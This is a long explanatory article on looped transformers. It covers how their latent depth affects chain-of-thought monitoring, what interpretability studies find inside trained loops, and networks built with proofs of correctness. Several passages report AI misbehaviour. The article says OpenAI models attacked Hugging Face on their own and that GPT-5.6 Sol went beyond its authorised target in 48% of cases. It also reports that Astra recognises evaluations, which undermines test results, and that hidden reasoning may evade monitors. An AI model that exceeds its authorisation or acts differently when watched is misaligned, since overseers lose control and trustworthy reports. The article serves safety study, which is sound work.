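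The depth count restarts at each readable token, so a model that reasons for hours in ordinary text has the same depth as a single pass through its layers with the longest context it uses. COCONUT, an experimental design from Meta, feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If it does this 1,000 times, its depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. A looped transformer's depth can fall anywhere between these two, depending on how many times the loop runs.

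### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values that represent each token, the length is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number. The logarithms come from the sums in a transformer, since adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds.

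A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and context length are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. A looped version of this model would run its middle 40 layers more than once.

| Passes through the middle 40 layers | Layers each token goes through | Approximate depth |
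|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5,160 |
| 2 | 100 | 8,600 |
| 3 | 140 | 12,040 |
| 4 | 180 | 15,480 |

The highest depth that Redwood found among open models that reason in text is about 17,000, so even the version with four passes is within the existing range. This comparison is a little generous, because the maximum seems to come from a model of unusual design. A standard transformer of this width would need almost 200 layers to reach 17,000. Redwood says two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have far more depth per layer than standard transformers. It attributes DeepSeek's high figure to a flaw in the definition, because the long chains behind it do very little computation.

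OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, but if GPT-4 had a depth of 5,160, the factor of two in Pachocki's statement would allow a depth of up to 10,320, enough for two passes in the table but not three. A model within this limit would still have to write down most of a long calculation.

Redwood Research nevertheless considers a doubling significant, equivalent to years of growth in models that reason in text. Although a doubling is tiny compared with what COCONUT's design would allow, it is large compared with the past trend, because developers have mostly added computation by letting models write more.

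### The dispute over the loop

In response to the news, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, was another critic. He recalled an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

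According to Kahn, others worried mainly about the precedent. They feared that competitors would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Little prevents this technically, since a developer can add passes without adding parameters. Kahn describes looping as a way to save computing power, but in the smaller models it did so mainly when it replaced written reasoning, which is the use that worries the critics.

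Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". There is good evidence for such reasons. draganover compiles data showing that models that predict text better after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) can also do more without written reasoning. Ordinary progress would therefore weaken monitoring even if nobody built a looped model. The November study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, reports the same link. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. But the study lists "some architectural changes" among the things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so architecture matters too.

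In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this kind of monitoring was imperfect, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* raised the concern that changes in training, data or scale could weaken it. Some argue that written reasoning was never a dependable record, so a loop takes away less than the critics suggest. These limits are a good reason not to rely on the chain of thought alone, but the test results make them a weaker reason to give it up.

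How serious the loss is also depends on the alternatives. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds no promising backup at OpenAI and predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. OpenAI says it is investigating other methods, including monitoring a model's activations. It also says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it does not say where the limit is.

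OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by its better behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. However, Astra often recognises tests. Apollo Research evaluated the model before release and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour it measured weak evidence in either direction. If a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, monitoring in real use matters more.

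### Did looping cause the decline?

Public evidence is not enough to settle this question. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may differ in architecture, but OpenAI also changed the mix of training data and the grading during reinforcement learning.

The strongest sign that a loop contributed is that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. A loop lets a model perform more dependent steps before each token, which should increase this ability and shorten chains of thought, and both changes occurred. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but considers the evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. However, better initial training would have similar effects. The time horizon grew almost ninefold, but it is measured in minutes of human work, which cannot be converted into layers, so nobody knows how much of the growth a given increase in depth could explain.

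The evidence suggests that the loop did not cause the rise in Astra's controllability. OpenAI found that controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning. If the architecture stayed the same throughout that training, it cannot by itself explain the increase, though it might have made the training more effective. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not specifically cause the rise. That statement does not cover Astra's shorter chains of thought or its greater ability to work without them, and OpenAI reports that this ability and controllability rose together.

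Raschka also leaves open whether looping is related to hidden reasoning. According to a summary on the news site Sify, he considers the connection much weaker than some headlines suggest. AISI's tests of leading models suggest a wider trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

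To separate the causes, a developer could train two models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning, one with a loop and one without, and match them in overall ability. If only the looped model became harder to monitor, the loop would be the likely cause. Running Astra with fewer passes would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret because looped models often perform badly with fewer passes than they had in training.

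### What a depth figure can establish

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish the approximate depths of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to let outsiders verify them. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, so the outsiders would not need to see the designs. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 has a similar form, but outsiders cannot calculate GPT-4's depth.

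A model with a depth of 15,480 dependent steps cannot complete a task between two readable tokens if every circuit for the task, within the allowed number of gates, needs more steps than that. This limit holds whatever the model's weights or training, so a checker can rely on it without understanding the model.

The depth limit does not translate directly into a number of program steps. A simple program that computes the parity of a million bits takes a million sequential steps, but a circuit can combine the bits in pairs and finish in 20 rounds. A depth of a few thousand therefore allows a great deal of hidden computation, provided that much of it can happen in parallel.

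Depth also doesn't indicate what a model does with the steps available. The architecture sets the depth, so a model with random weights has the same depth as it does after training, when it can write software. Of two trained models with a depth of 15,480, one could use its steps to check a proof and the other to plan a deception. To tell them apart, a checker would have to decode the latent states between the tokens or test how the models behave.

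## What has been found in the latent states of trained loops

Researchers study what a trained loop does between two written tokens by reading its latent state after each pass, and sometimes by altering that state to see how the answer changes. The clearest results come from small networks trained on puzzles, because the experimenter knows the correct intermediate steps.

### Parity: a state that returns every four passes

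In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer looped transformer to compute parity, using one pass per digit. After training on inputs of up to 21 digits, it answered every 40-digit test input correctly.

The researchers first estimated how strongly the training examples influenced each pass. Their method compares the gradients of the error for two examples. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one example helps with the other. A loop's gradient is a sum with one term per pass, so the estimate can also be split by pass. For the 40-digit input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four passes.

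The latent state followed the same cycle. States four passes apart had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The states formed four clusters when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, and after a brief start-up phase the state moved through these clusters in a fixed order.

A program that reads one digit per pass and remembers the running parity would also move in a cycle of four, because the input itself produces such a pattern:

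| Digits read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity | even | odd | odd | even | even | odd | odd | even |

The same program would not cycle on a less regular input, so the period alone does not show that the network has only four states.

Kaissis and colleagues therefore replaced the network's readout with a lookup table, which finds the cluster closest to the final state and returns the parity recorded for that cluster. They filled in the table from a small set of alternating inputs, and it was right on all other alternating inputs, including some longer than those in training. This is a weak test, because the parity of 0101… depends only on its length, and a counter that restarts every four passes would also succeed. The table also scored about 93% on the 40-digit test set, which is more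 informative because all its inputs have the same length. Such a counter would give the same answer for every input and score about 50%.

The clusters therefore contain information about parity, but they miss something the network uses, since the network made no errors on this set. The table also replaces only the readout. The network still had to run all 40 passes, so the experiment does not show that a four-state program could replace the loop.

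The same method gave a less clear result for a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. On school mathematics problems, the last few passes had nearly all the influence, whether the model ran for 2 passes or 16. The researchers suggest that the latent state may encode the model's progress through the loop. A simpler possibility is that each pass shrinks the differences between states. The gradient would then shrink by a similar factor for each pass it is propagated back through, so the last passes would dominate even if the latent state didn't keep count of them.

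### Which hop each pass performs

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task with more intermediate steps. The network reads a shuffled list of 16 arrows that connect 16 nodes in a cycle, then a starting node and a number of hops, and has to name the node where the hops end. For example, four hops from node 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The training data included questions of every length from 1 to 15 hops but never the nodes along the way.

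The main looped network ran a block of four layers eight times. The researchers compared it with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which had eight times as many parameters. At the learning rate used for most experiments, all five looped networks learned the task and none of the ordinary ones did. At a lower rate, four of the five ordinary networks learned it too.

The researchers trained linear probes to locate the intermediate nodes. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a known quantity from weighted sums of the state's entries, so it can do little computing itself. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others with different cycles. They then subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, and counted a node as readable if the difference was at least 0.5. The table shows the first layer at which each node of a four-hop question became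 readable, for one network of each type trained at the lower learning rate.

| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The looped network reached the nodes in its second, third, fourth and fifth passes. The ordinary network did nearly all its visible computation in its last seven layers.

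The number of hops per pass depended on how many passes the network had. On eight-hop questions, two of three networks with 16 passes advanced about one hop per pass and finished by pass 12. Networks with eight passes took about two passes for the first hop and later made two hops in a single pass. Networks with four passes, each through eight layers, made several hops per pass.

One network with 16 passes did not fit this pattern. It answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, but the probes never detected the nodes at hops 2 to 7. It may have stored these nodes in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or it may have used a different method.

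### Swapping one run's state into another

A probe can find information that the network ignores, so Sesodia and colleagues used two further methods to check whether the loop uses the nodes.

One method, the logit lens, stops the loop early and sends the state through the model's own output layer. In one network with eight passes, the output layer gave the fourth node a probability of 0.53 after pass 4 and the seventh node a probability of 1.00 after pass 7. This worked for only one network in each configuration. In the others, the output layer gave almost no probability to the intermediate nodes.

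The other method copies the state from one run into another. Suppose one question starts at node 3 and leads to node 9, and a second question, about the same cycle, starts at node 0 and leads to node 7. The researchers ran the first question for two passes, copied in the second run's state at the positions where the network writes its answer, and let the loop continue. If the network relies on this state, it should now answer 7. On six-hop questions, two of three networks always gave the second run's answer when the swap came after pass 2 or later, and the third always did when it came after pass 6 or later. An untrained network gave neither answer.

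This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but not that it stores the current node. A state that stored the second question's starting node or its finished answer would have the same effect.

A harder test used two different cycles with the same starting node. If the state stores only the current node, the network should continue from that node along the arrows of the first cycle. Only one of five networks with eight passes did this more often than chance (about 6%), and it did so in at most 19% of cases. None of the networks with 16 passes did better than chance.

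The swap may have failed because the copied state also contains information about the old cycle's arrows. The swap also creates a combination that no real input would produce. A simulation relation only has to hold for states that can occur, so the failure does not rule one out. The evidence that each pass moves a current node forward therefore comes mainly from the probes.

### Eight looped language models

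Ordinary text has no agreed list of correct intermediate steps, so Olszowiec and colleagues asked simpler questions about eight looped language models, such as when the latent state stops moving and when the most likely next token stops changing. They decoded the latent state after every pass with each model's own output stage. They counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones, and a token as decided once the top prediction stayed the same for all remaining passes.

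| Model | Tokens whose state settles | Answer tokens decided after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 10–19% | 76–89% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | 98–100% | 33% (96% after two passes) |
| Huginn | 98–100% | 33% (90% after 8 to 11 passes) |

The 76–89% range covers all the models in those rows and two versions of Ouro with extra training in reasoning. A model's state settling is different from its predicted token becoming fixed. Ouro 1.4B's predicted token is usually fixed early, while its state keeps changing, and Huginn's top prediction changes about 1.5 times per token before its state settles.

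These figures were almost the same on harder mathematics problems. This suggests that, for most tokens, the later passes strengthen a prediction the model has already made. However, these models wrote out their solutions, and many tokens in a written solution are easy to predict. A few tokens that need a long hidden calculation would barely affect the averages.

Adding random noise to the starting state showed where each model stores the prompt. Noise four times the size of the state made the carry loops, Ouro and LoopUS, produce broken text or fluent text on unrelated subjects. The re-read loops answered about as well as before even with noise fifty times the size of the state, as expected, since they start from random numbers.

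With a smaller disturbance, noise twice the size of the state, Ouro 1.4B refused 25% of a set of safety-related requests, down from 73%. Of the 73 responses that were no longer refusals, only 12 complied with the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began reasoning but never reached an answer.

### Looking for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether Huginn works through arithmetic step by step inside its loop. They told it to give only the final answer to problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If it does work step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent in the decoded state before the final result, 7. They used 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly and in which both results were single digits.

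Both numbers rose quickly towards the top of the list of likely tokens, and the final result generally ranked higher from the start. The order briefly reversed around pass 6, and the researchers did not explain why. They concluded there was little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but did not rule one out.

The decoded tokens depended heavily on the choice of decoder. When Lu and colleagues decoded the state after the loop's fourth and last layer directly into tokens, they got words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but decoding the same state through the whole output stage gave digits. After the first layer, direct decoding gave digits and the output stage gave words such as "clarification". An unreadable result may therefore mean only that the decoder does not suit that layer.

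BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, from a 30-hour research project, is more optimistic. For 732 + 359, the third digit decoded from Huginn's state changed from 0 to 9 between passes 22 and 23, correcting the answer to 1091. But the change does not look like a step of written addition, because adding the tens and then the carry would have changed the digit from 8 to 9.

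Sesodia and colleagues offer two reasons why they found steps and Lu and colleagues did not. First, Lu and colleagues trained no probes, and in the permutation task probes found nodes that the output layer did not show. Second, Huginn was trained with a random number of passes, so it had no fixed number over which to spread the steps. A third possibility is that Huginn performs few such steps. Without written reasoning, it solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 passes, 4.9% with 32, and no more than that with up to 256. With written reasoning, it solved 25% to 38%, depending on how strictly answers were scored.

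### What probes find and what the model reports

A model may not express useful information that its latent state contains. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) asked Ouro to judge whether answers were safe and whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They also trained linear probes on 16,000 examples per task to make the same judgements from Ouro's latent state. They repeated both measurements with one to eight passes.

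With more passes, the model's written judgements became more accurate overall while the probes slowly became less accurate, so the gap between them narrowed. Some of the probes' decline may come from running Ouro for more than the four passes it was trained with. The permutation networks also lost information, and their probes could read a node for only about two passes after the walk had moved on.

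In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added a vector representing a concept to Ouro's latent state and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and what the thought was about. The model identified the concept more accurately only when they added the vector in the last pass. They conclude that Ouro does not continuously monitor its own state. But later passes may have weakened or changed the vector before the model could report it.

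These results are a reason for a monitor to record the state after every pass, because the final state and the model's own report can both lack information that was present in earlier states.

### Can a flexible mapping find any algorithm in any network?

All these studies depend on a mapping from vectors to meanings, and a researcher who can choose any mapping may find whatever they are looking for. Philosophers have long discussed this problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains the idea with a rock. Someone could pair the rock's first state with a program's first state, its second with the program's second, and so on through the whole run.

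*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a modern version for neural networks. It considers swap tests like those on the permutation networks. A researcher replaces one variable of an algorithm with its value from another input, replaces the matching part of the network's state with its value from that same input, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. A mapping defines which part of the state matches the variable. If this mapping can be any reversible function, then under a few further assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always lead to different states.

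This is because such a state still identifies the input. The mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and then select a state that makes the network output it. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation itself, like a decoder that runs a program on a list of stored inputs.

In experiments that went further than the theorem, language models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Models with random weights could not do this task at all, but with a flexible mapping they passed 100% of the swap tests.

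### Simple mappings, counterfactuals and new inputs

The usual reply to Putnam is that a program also determines what would have happened with a different input, whereas the mapping for the rock covers only one actual run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this reply into a definition. A system implements an algorithm if interventions on the system have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm, after a translation from a permitted class. The choice of permitted class matters because, by the theorem, a flexible enough translation can get the counterfactuals right too.

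Many researchers therefore allow only linear mappings. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear mappings became more successful during training, roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas flexible mappings succeeded even before training. However, some networks store information in non-linear form, which a linear mapping would miss.

It is also not a complete safeguard. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Adding the ones digits produces a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11. Copying the no-carry value from the second problem into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81. The team found a linear mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that reliably produced this effect, but it did so by linking two unrelated directions in the state. One direction separated problems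 with a carry from those without, and moving the state along the other changed the answer by 10.

Removing both directions lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. A similar mapping could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense in addition. Removing a supposed variable is therefore a useful extra check, though other parts of a model can sometimes compensate.

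A mapping can also be checked on new inputs. In the sentence task, a flexible mapping trained on one set of names did poorly on sentences with different names, because it had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable. New sentences with the old names would not have revealed this problem, so a test set has to differ from the training set in a way that matters to the claimed algorithm.

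### How far the evidence reaches

The triviality objection is weak against the permutation study, because a flexible mapping is unlikely to explain the steps it found. There are about 1.3 trillion ways to arrange 16 nodes in a cycle, and each probe has only about 4,100 weights, so a probe that works on new cycles cannot have memorised them. The parity study also uses a simple decoder, a four-state table, and the table's 93% score on new inputs is evidence that the clusters matter.

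Such results support predictions about inputs similar to those tested. In two of the permutation networks, all swaps from pass 2 onwards succeeded on 400 pairs of prompts. If these pairs are a random sample, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.75%. But a simulation relation allows no failures, and a rare kind of input could fail every time without appearing in such a sample. One stronger test would be to extract a program from the states and run it without the network.

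For the large language models, nobody has yet proposed a specific algorithm that such tests could confirm or refute. The evidence shows when the models' predictions form and what information their states contain, but not what procedure the models carry out from one pass to the next.

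## Networks that come with a proof of correctness

Researchers who study trained loops start from finished weights and try to work out which program, if any, the network runs. Proving a network correct is much easier when someone chooses its weights to meet a specification. Compilers such as Tracr do this for programs written in a special language. In November 2026, several groups showed that language models can choose the weights from an ordinary description, and one group proved that many of the resulting networks are correct.

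### Weight-space programming

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) gave the name "weight-space programming" to the technique of reading, editing or writing a network's weights by reasoning about what each part should compute, without a training loop. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra, which could not run code, wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout in a single reply. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

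In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They consider the trained network a weak baseline because other researchers have reported 679 with better-tuned training, though perhaps under different conditions. Astra did just as well on two mirrored versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it had not simply memorised a network.

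The written network is a program in another form. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two language models, which translated them into Python without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 21 written transformers for language tasks from an earlier project, where 99% of the parameters are exactly zero and 95% of the rest are small integers or powers of two.

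Such simple weights make proofs much easier. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude plain-language specifications, and Claude wrote short Python programs that set the weights of small networks. The researchers then tried to prove each network correct in the 32-bit arithmetic it runs in.

### When testing every input is a proof

Rounding can make the same network give different answers on different machines. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first, and then adding their sum to 16,777,216, gives 16,777,218. Chips and software libraries add terms in different orders, so a network that passes a test on one machine may fail it on another.

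Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition, which they call float safety, that rules this out. Each unit of a network adds up several products of weights and inputs, plus a constant. Suppose all these terms are whole-number multiples of some power of two, the grid unit. For each unit, let M be the sum of the terms' absolute values, counted in grid units. The condition is

M ≤ 2²⁴

Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1.25, inputs 1 and 3, and a constant of 2. The terms are 0.5, −3.75 and 2. With a grid unit of 0.25, they are 2, −15 and 8 units, so M is 2 + 15 + 8 = 25.

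Whatever the order of addition, every partial sum is a whole number of grid units between −M and M. The 32-bit format represents all such numbers exactly, provided the grid unit is not extremely large or small, so no rounding occurs. If the condition holds for every unit in the network and every input in the domain, the network gives the same result as it would with perfect arithmetic. Running it once on each input and finding every output correct then proves it correct for any order of addition.

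The condition fails for networks with weights such as 0.01, which have no short binary form. For these networks, the researchers calculate the largest possible rounding error and compare it with the error needed to change the answer. In a network that reads Roman numerals up to 3,999, the total error is at most 0.0088, and an error would have to reach 0.5 to change the result.

Testing every input also exposed a mistake in a network that gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. Claude had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer wrong by one day. Correcting the constant made the network exact.

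### A checksum with 10¹⁶ inputs

The Luhn checksum catches typing errors in card numbers. For a 16-digit number, the rule is to double every second digit, starting with the first, and to add the two digits of any result above 9. The number is valid if the sum of all the resulting digits is divisible by 10. In the shorter number 18, for example, the 1 becomes 2, and 2 + 8 = 10, so the number is valid.

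The written network feeds the 16 digits into 192 hidden units and has two outputs, "valid" and "invalid". Testing all 10¹⁶ numbers at a billion per second would take almost four months, so the researchers used dynamic programming, which groups inputs that lead to the same state.

1. Before any digit, each hidden unit's sum is just its constant.
2. The checker tries all ten digits in the first position. For each, it records the hidden units' sums and the remainder of the true Luhn total after division by 10.
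3. If two strings of digits give the same sums and the same remainder, the checker keeps only one of them, because any further digits will change both in the same way.
4. The checker repeats this for the other positions. After the last digit, it checks the network's output for every state that is left.

All the hidden units in use depend on the same running total, which can be anything from 0 to 16 × 9 = 144, so there are 145 states at the end. The check requires at most 145 × 10 × 16 = 23,200 steps and took 0.11 seconds. M never exceeds 44,405, so the result holds for the 32-bit network.

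The method depends on many inputs leading to the same state. In a trained network with irregular weights, nearly every string of digits could give slightly different sums, so the checker would have few states to merge.

Training did not produce a working network for this task. After about 10 million examples, networks of the same design were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. One likely reason is that a partial solution is useless. If the digits are random, knowing any 15 of them leaves the chance that the number is valid at exactly 1 in 10. The researchers also prove that, across a large family of similar checksums, the gradient contains almost no information about which checksum produced the examples. This result is consistent with the failure but does not prove that training on the Luhn checksum must fail.

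### Shortest paths in graphs of every size

Another of the written networks finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node in a graph whose edges have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. It runs as a loop, so the same weights work for any number of nodes and passes.

Each node v stores a closeness c(v), which is 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far. The starting node begins at 4,096 and all others at 0. At each pass, a node looks at its neighbours, subtracts the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's closeness, and takes the largest result, m. It then updates its own value to

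c′ = ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c)

which is the larger of c and m. Suppose the start S has an edge of length 5 to A and one of length 2 to B, and an edge of length 1 connects A and B.

| Pass | c(S) | c(A) | c(B) | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | not found | not found |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,091 | 4,094 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,093 | 4,094 | 3 | 2 |

At the second pass, the network discovers that the route to A through B is shorter.

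The proof starts with a computer check that the update returns the larger of c and m for every c from 0 to 4,096 and every m from −5 to 4,096, about 16.8 million pairs. Induction then shows that, after t passes, each node's closeness is 4,096 minus the length of the shortest route with at most t edges, or 0 if that route is longer than 4,096 or does not exist. This is true before the first pass, and each correct update extends it to routes with one more edge. In a graph with n nodes, a shortest route never needs more than n − 1 edges, so n − 1 passes are enough.

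This is a simulation relation whose decoder just subtracts c from 4,096. One pass of the network matches one round of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

The proof also shows exactly where the network fails. Closeness cannot fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for any distance above 4,096. On a chain whose edges each have length 5, it gives the correct distance of 4,095 for the 819th node after the start, but it gives 4,096 for the 820th, which is at distance 4,100. The researchers correctly predicted this failure point before running the network. Earlier tests had not revealed it because they used graphs of at most 200 nodes, in which no distance can exceed 995.

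Replacing 4,096 with a larger constant could make the limit much higher but not remove it, because the float-safety condition only allows constants up to about 8.4 million in this design.

A similar local proof covers a network that measures distances in mazes. The network is exact on grids of every size if it runs for enough passes, up to about 1.39 million. The researchers also trained networks of the same type, but four times as wide, on mazes of up to 10 × 10 cells. These got about 99% of cells right at that size but less than 0.2% on 30 × 30 mazes.

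### Twelve of 15 networks, and 25 of 30

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of their 15 networks exact, including the corrected day-of-week network. The table shows some of the others.

| Network | Nonzero parameters | Inputs covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic and logic | 626 | All 327,680 | Test every input |
| Internet routing | 226 | All 2³² addresses | Test all patterns of the 20 bits the network uses |
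| Sudoku checker | 2,674 | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Compare the weights with a template proved correct |
| Chess: is the king in check? | 2,337 | All boards that meet a few basic rules | Automatic logic solver |
| Gene finder | 587 | DNA sequences of every length, with a fixed starting point | Check all 192 transitions from three reachable states |

Three of the networks lack such a proof. One calculates income tax, and its answer is provably within $1.90 of the correct amount. Another decodes noisy signals, and the third detects motion. Those last two tasks have no exact answer, so the researchers compared the networks with the best possible statistical rule.

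They then generated 30 new specifications with random tables, which Claude could not have memorised. They gave each one to a fresh session and counted only the first attempt. All ten checksums, all ten routing tables and all five calendars were provably exact. The five tax schedules were not exact, but they were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million.

If an error of up to $1 counts as a pass, Claude passed all 30 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 23, or 25 when it could think for longer and fix programs that crashed. The tasks covered only four familiar types of problem, so these results don't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar ones.

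The proofs also found errors that ordinary tests missed. The researchers changed single weights in correct networks and collected 567 changes that made a network wrong on at least one input. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them, while the exact checks caught all 567.

### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes 32-bit arithmetic or better at every step. Many graphics cards and software libraries switch to less precise formats to save time, or compute convolutions by shortcuts that produce different intermediate values. In a 16-bit format, the shortest-path network can be wrong at the first node. With an edge of length 5, it has to store 4,091, but between 2,048 and 4,096 the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats can represent only even numbers.

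Inputs outside the stated domain are another risk because the network does not flag them. For example, the calendar network returns a weekday even for a date that does not exist. Some checks are easy to add, such as treating a distance of 4,096 as "possibly too far".

A proof also cannot correct a wrong specification. If the specification used last year's tax rates, a network that implemented it perfectly would pass every check. Users also have to trust the program that did the checking, although they can rerun it on an ordinary processor, usually in less than a minute.

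Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands alone. A written network makes more sense on a chip that runs only neural networks, or as an exact component of a larger trained model. It can also serve as a test case for interpretability methods, as Tracr's models do.

### Can training produce an exact network?

In 2025, Back de Luca and colleagues proved that neural networks can learn to execute instructions exactly. The proof relies on splitting a calculation into local rules, such as how to add one pair of bits, and giving the network one training example per rule. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs.

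In the theory of infinitely wide networks that the proof uses, the average prediction for one bit of the output is

μ = w₁·(matching examples with this bit set) + w₀·(other examples with this bit set)

An example matches if its rule applies to the current input. The weight w₁ is positive, and w₀ is zero or negative, so the other examples interfere with the answer. When the correct bit is 1, exactly one matching example has it set. The prediction is then positive as long as fewer than −w₁/w₀ examples interfere. For addition, this limit is 4 and at most one example interferes, so μ always has the right sign.

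A single network can still be wrong, because random starting weights shift its prediction away from the average. Averaging the predictions of enough independently trained networks makes the probability of any error as small as desired. For addition, the number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits. The system rounds the result after every step, which keeps errors from building up, as the snap does in the parity example.

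No real network is infinitely wide, and the theorem only concerns the probability that training succeeds, so anyone relying on a particular trained network would still have to check it. This can be done for some trained networks, including those that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restricted to discrete states. In Back de Luca and colleagues' design, adding memory makes the input larger, so the network has to be trained again.

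### Verifying a transformer's program

Another approach is to verify a program that describes a transformer rather than the transformer's weights. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, the counting-based language that compiles exactly into softmax transformers. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether square brackets are balanced, as in [[][]]. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and records a violation if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones. It accepts the text if there was no violation and the final counts are equal.

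The researchers translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control systems that has powerful verification tools. One of these tools, Kind2, can then prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts of any length, or produce a text on which they differ. The researchers used this to search for simpler versions of 18 known programs, and found them for 15 within their 300-second time limit. For each of those 15, the proofs took between 10 and 91 seconds in total.

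No algorithm can answer such questions for every C-RASP program, so the tool sometimes fails to reach a conclusion. C-RASP also cannot express parity. A more serious limitation is that a proof about the program applies to a trained transformer only if the transformer provably computes the same function. Existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised transformers.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

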